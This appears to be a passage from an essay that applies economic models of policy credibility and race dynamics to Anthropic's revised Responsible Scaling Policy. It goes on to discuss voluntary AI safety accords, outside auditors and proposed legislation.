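Types can also change. Anthropic's policy changed without a change of chief executive, since Amodei ran the company throughout this period. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who pressed for the revision, was not at the company when it made the original promises. A stock market listing would also bring in new owners. Hermle and Leicht argue that even a company founded for the sake of safety comes under pressure to act like any other profit-seeking firm, because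 it needs capital to stay at the frontier.

Amador and Phelan's model fits AI companies' safety promises better than Barro's does, because it allows a government's type to change unnoticed. Suppose outsiders are certain today that a company is committed, but think there is a 5 percent chance each year that it will stop being committed. Without new evidence, after five years they will be only 77 percent confident that it still is.

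Anthropic has some protection against such drift. Under version 3.0, its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These rules make a change of type more visible, but the board can rewrite them because they are part of the policy.

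### Rewriting a promise in the open

Anthropic announced its change and explained it at length, which is different from breaking a promise in secret. The models give different predictions of how much an open change like this should damage a company's reputation.

In Barro and Gordon's model, a breach is inflation the public did not expect. A government that announces a higher rate before workers settle their wages, and then delivers it, surprises nobody and loses no trust. By that standard Anthropic committed no breach, since it withdrew its promise before declaring any model subject to a pause. But in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had already based career decisions. Another recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky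 accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but had seen few specific examples of people relying on it.

Barro's model supports a harsher reading, because a committed type cannot withdraw its promise. A company that withdraws its promise when keeping it is about to hurt the company has therefore shown that it is opportunistic. Grossman and Van Huyck's excusable default allows a more generous reading, that everyone understood from the start that the promise would lapse in bad times. The escape clause supports this reading, since it applied if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. But it was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional.

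The closest match is probably a debt restructuring, which also openly replaces one promise with another. Countries that imposed larger losses on creditors later paid higher interest rates, which suggests that openness does not prevent a loss of trust. But a restructuring usually needs the consent of most creditors, while Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to version 3.0.

Canzoneri's model fits hidden breaches, such as a company quietly running weaker tests than it promised. Because outsiders see only the results, deterring cheating means they must sometimes punish a company that has done nothing wrong.

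Karnofsky rejects the idea that a promise means little if its maker can revise it at any time, because changing Anthropic's took a year of effort. A slow legislative procedure helps protect an independent central bank, but legislatures debate in public, so people can prepare for a new law. Anthropic's discussion was largely internal. Version 3.0 of its policy requires it to publish a change only by the day the change takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

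### How rivals change the temptation

Models of inflation and debt usually have one government facing the public or its lenders. An AI company also has competitors, and its defence of version 3.0 depends on how those competitors would react to a pause.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models this problem, as described by UChicago Harris (2026). Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people), and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Winning is very valuable, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hurts every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. When there are more firms, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is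 negative, because dropping out would end their chance of winning without protecting them from a rival's catastrophe.

In this model, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. An example with invented numbers shows why the commitment has to be credible. Suppose that each of two firms does best by spending on speed a share of its resources equal to 20 percent plus half its rival's share. Both then settle at 40 percent. If one can bind itself to 30 percent, the other does best at 35. But the first firm would then do better at 37.5 percent than at the 30 it promised. If the rival foresees this, it won't slow down, and both stay at 40. A policy that the company can revise is therefore not enough to produce the benefit.

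Karnofsky doubts that rivals would respond in this way even to a firm promise, and thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If the second firm in the example stays at 40 percent whatever the first one does, the first makes its own work somewhat safer but falls behind. Whether rivals would respond is the central disagreement about Anthropic's defence, and the known responses do not settle it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, but copying a policy while it demands little is no evidence that they would have matched a pause that required sacrifices.

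Version 3.0 makes some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. This resembles a strategy of cooperating only with those who cooperate, which is difficult because one company seldom knows what another is doing internally. Karnofsky thinks these promises will do little good or harm as written. The appendix that contains them was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

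Earlier research tried to solve the same problem by adding penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) modelled developers who could choose whether to sign a safety pledge. Only signatories who broke the pledge faced a penalty, from the other developers or from an institution, and this direct sanction made signatories keep it. This led to better results for society than punishing all risky development, which could hold back useful innovation.

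Existing sanctions are small. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, so the maximum fine equaled less than half an hour of revenue. Gallagher adds that Anthropic complies with the law through a separate and much vaguer document, so the penalty does not apply to the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

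### Auditors, laws and incumbents

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is meant to make companies' conduct easier to check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor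 on time. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the promises remain voluntary.

Auditors could help people see a breach, but an audit deters a company only if somebody acts on a bad result. An audit's value also depends on the standard it uses. Gallagher warns that a company can write easy rules for itself and then pass an audit against them, and points to financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells such services. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter test for the outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

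The government could add a sanction. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. That prospect might encourage companies to comply, but it is a weak threat while the administration openly prefers cooperation. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

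Amodei's November proposals go further because they call for a law, which would bind competitors too. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also wants the government to have the power to block risky training. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees.

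A law of this kind would remove the excuse that rivals are racing ahead. It would also take the decision away from the company, as delegation to a central bank takes monetary policy away from the government, although a later Congress could change the law. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise is much harder to check, because only Anthropic knows what it believes.

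*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf had made a related objection to Amodei's September essay, that the company leading in AI development should not decide how fast everyone may proceed. A costly licensing system could indeed protect large companies from new competitors.

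Under the Chicago model, a company's support for regulation is weak evidence about its motives, because even a firm that cares only about profit may want common rules that reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. More competitors also make the race more dangerous in the model, so rules that keep new firms out could reduce the risk of catastrophe and still leave the incumbents richer and more powerful. Whether rules reduce risk and whether they benefit incumbents are therefore separate questions, though the dispute tends to treat them as one.
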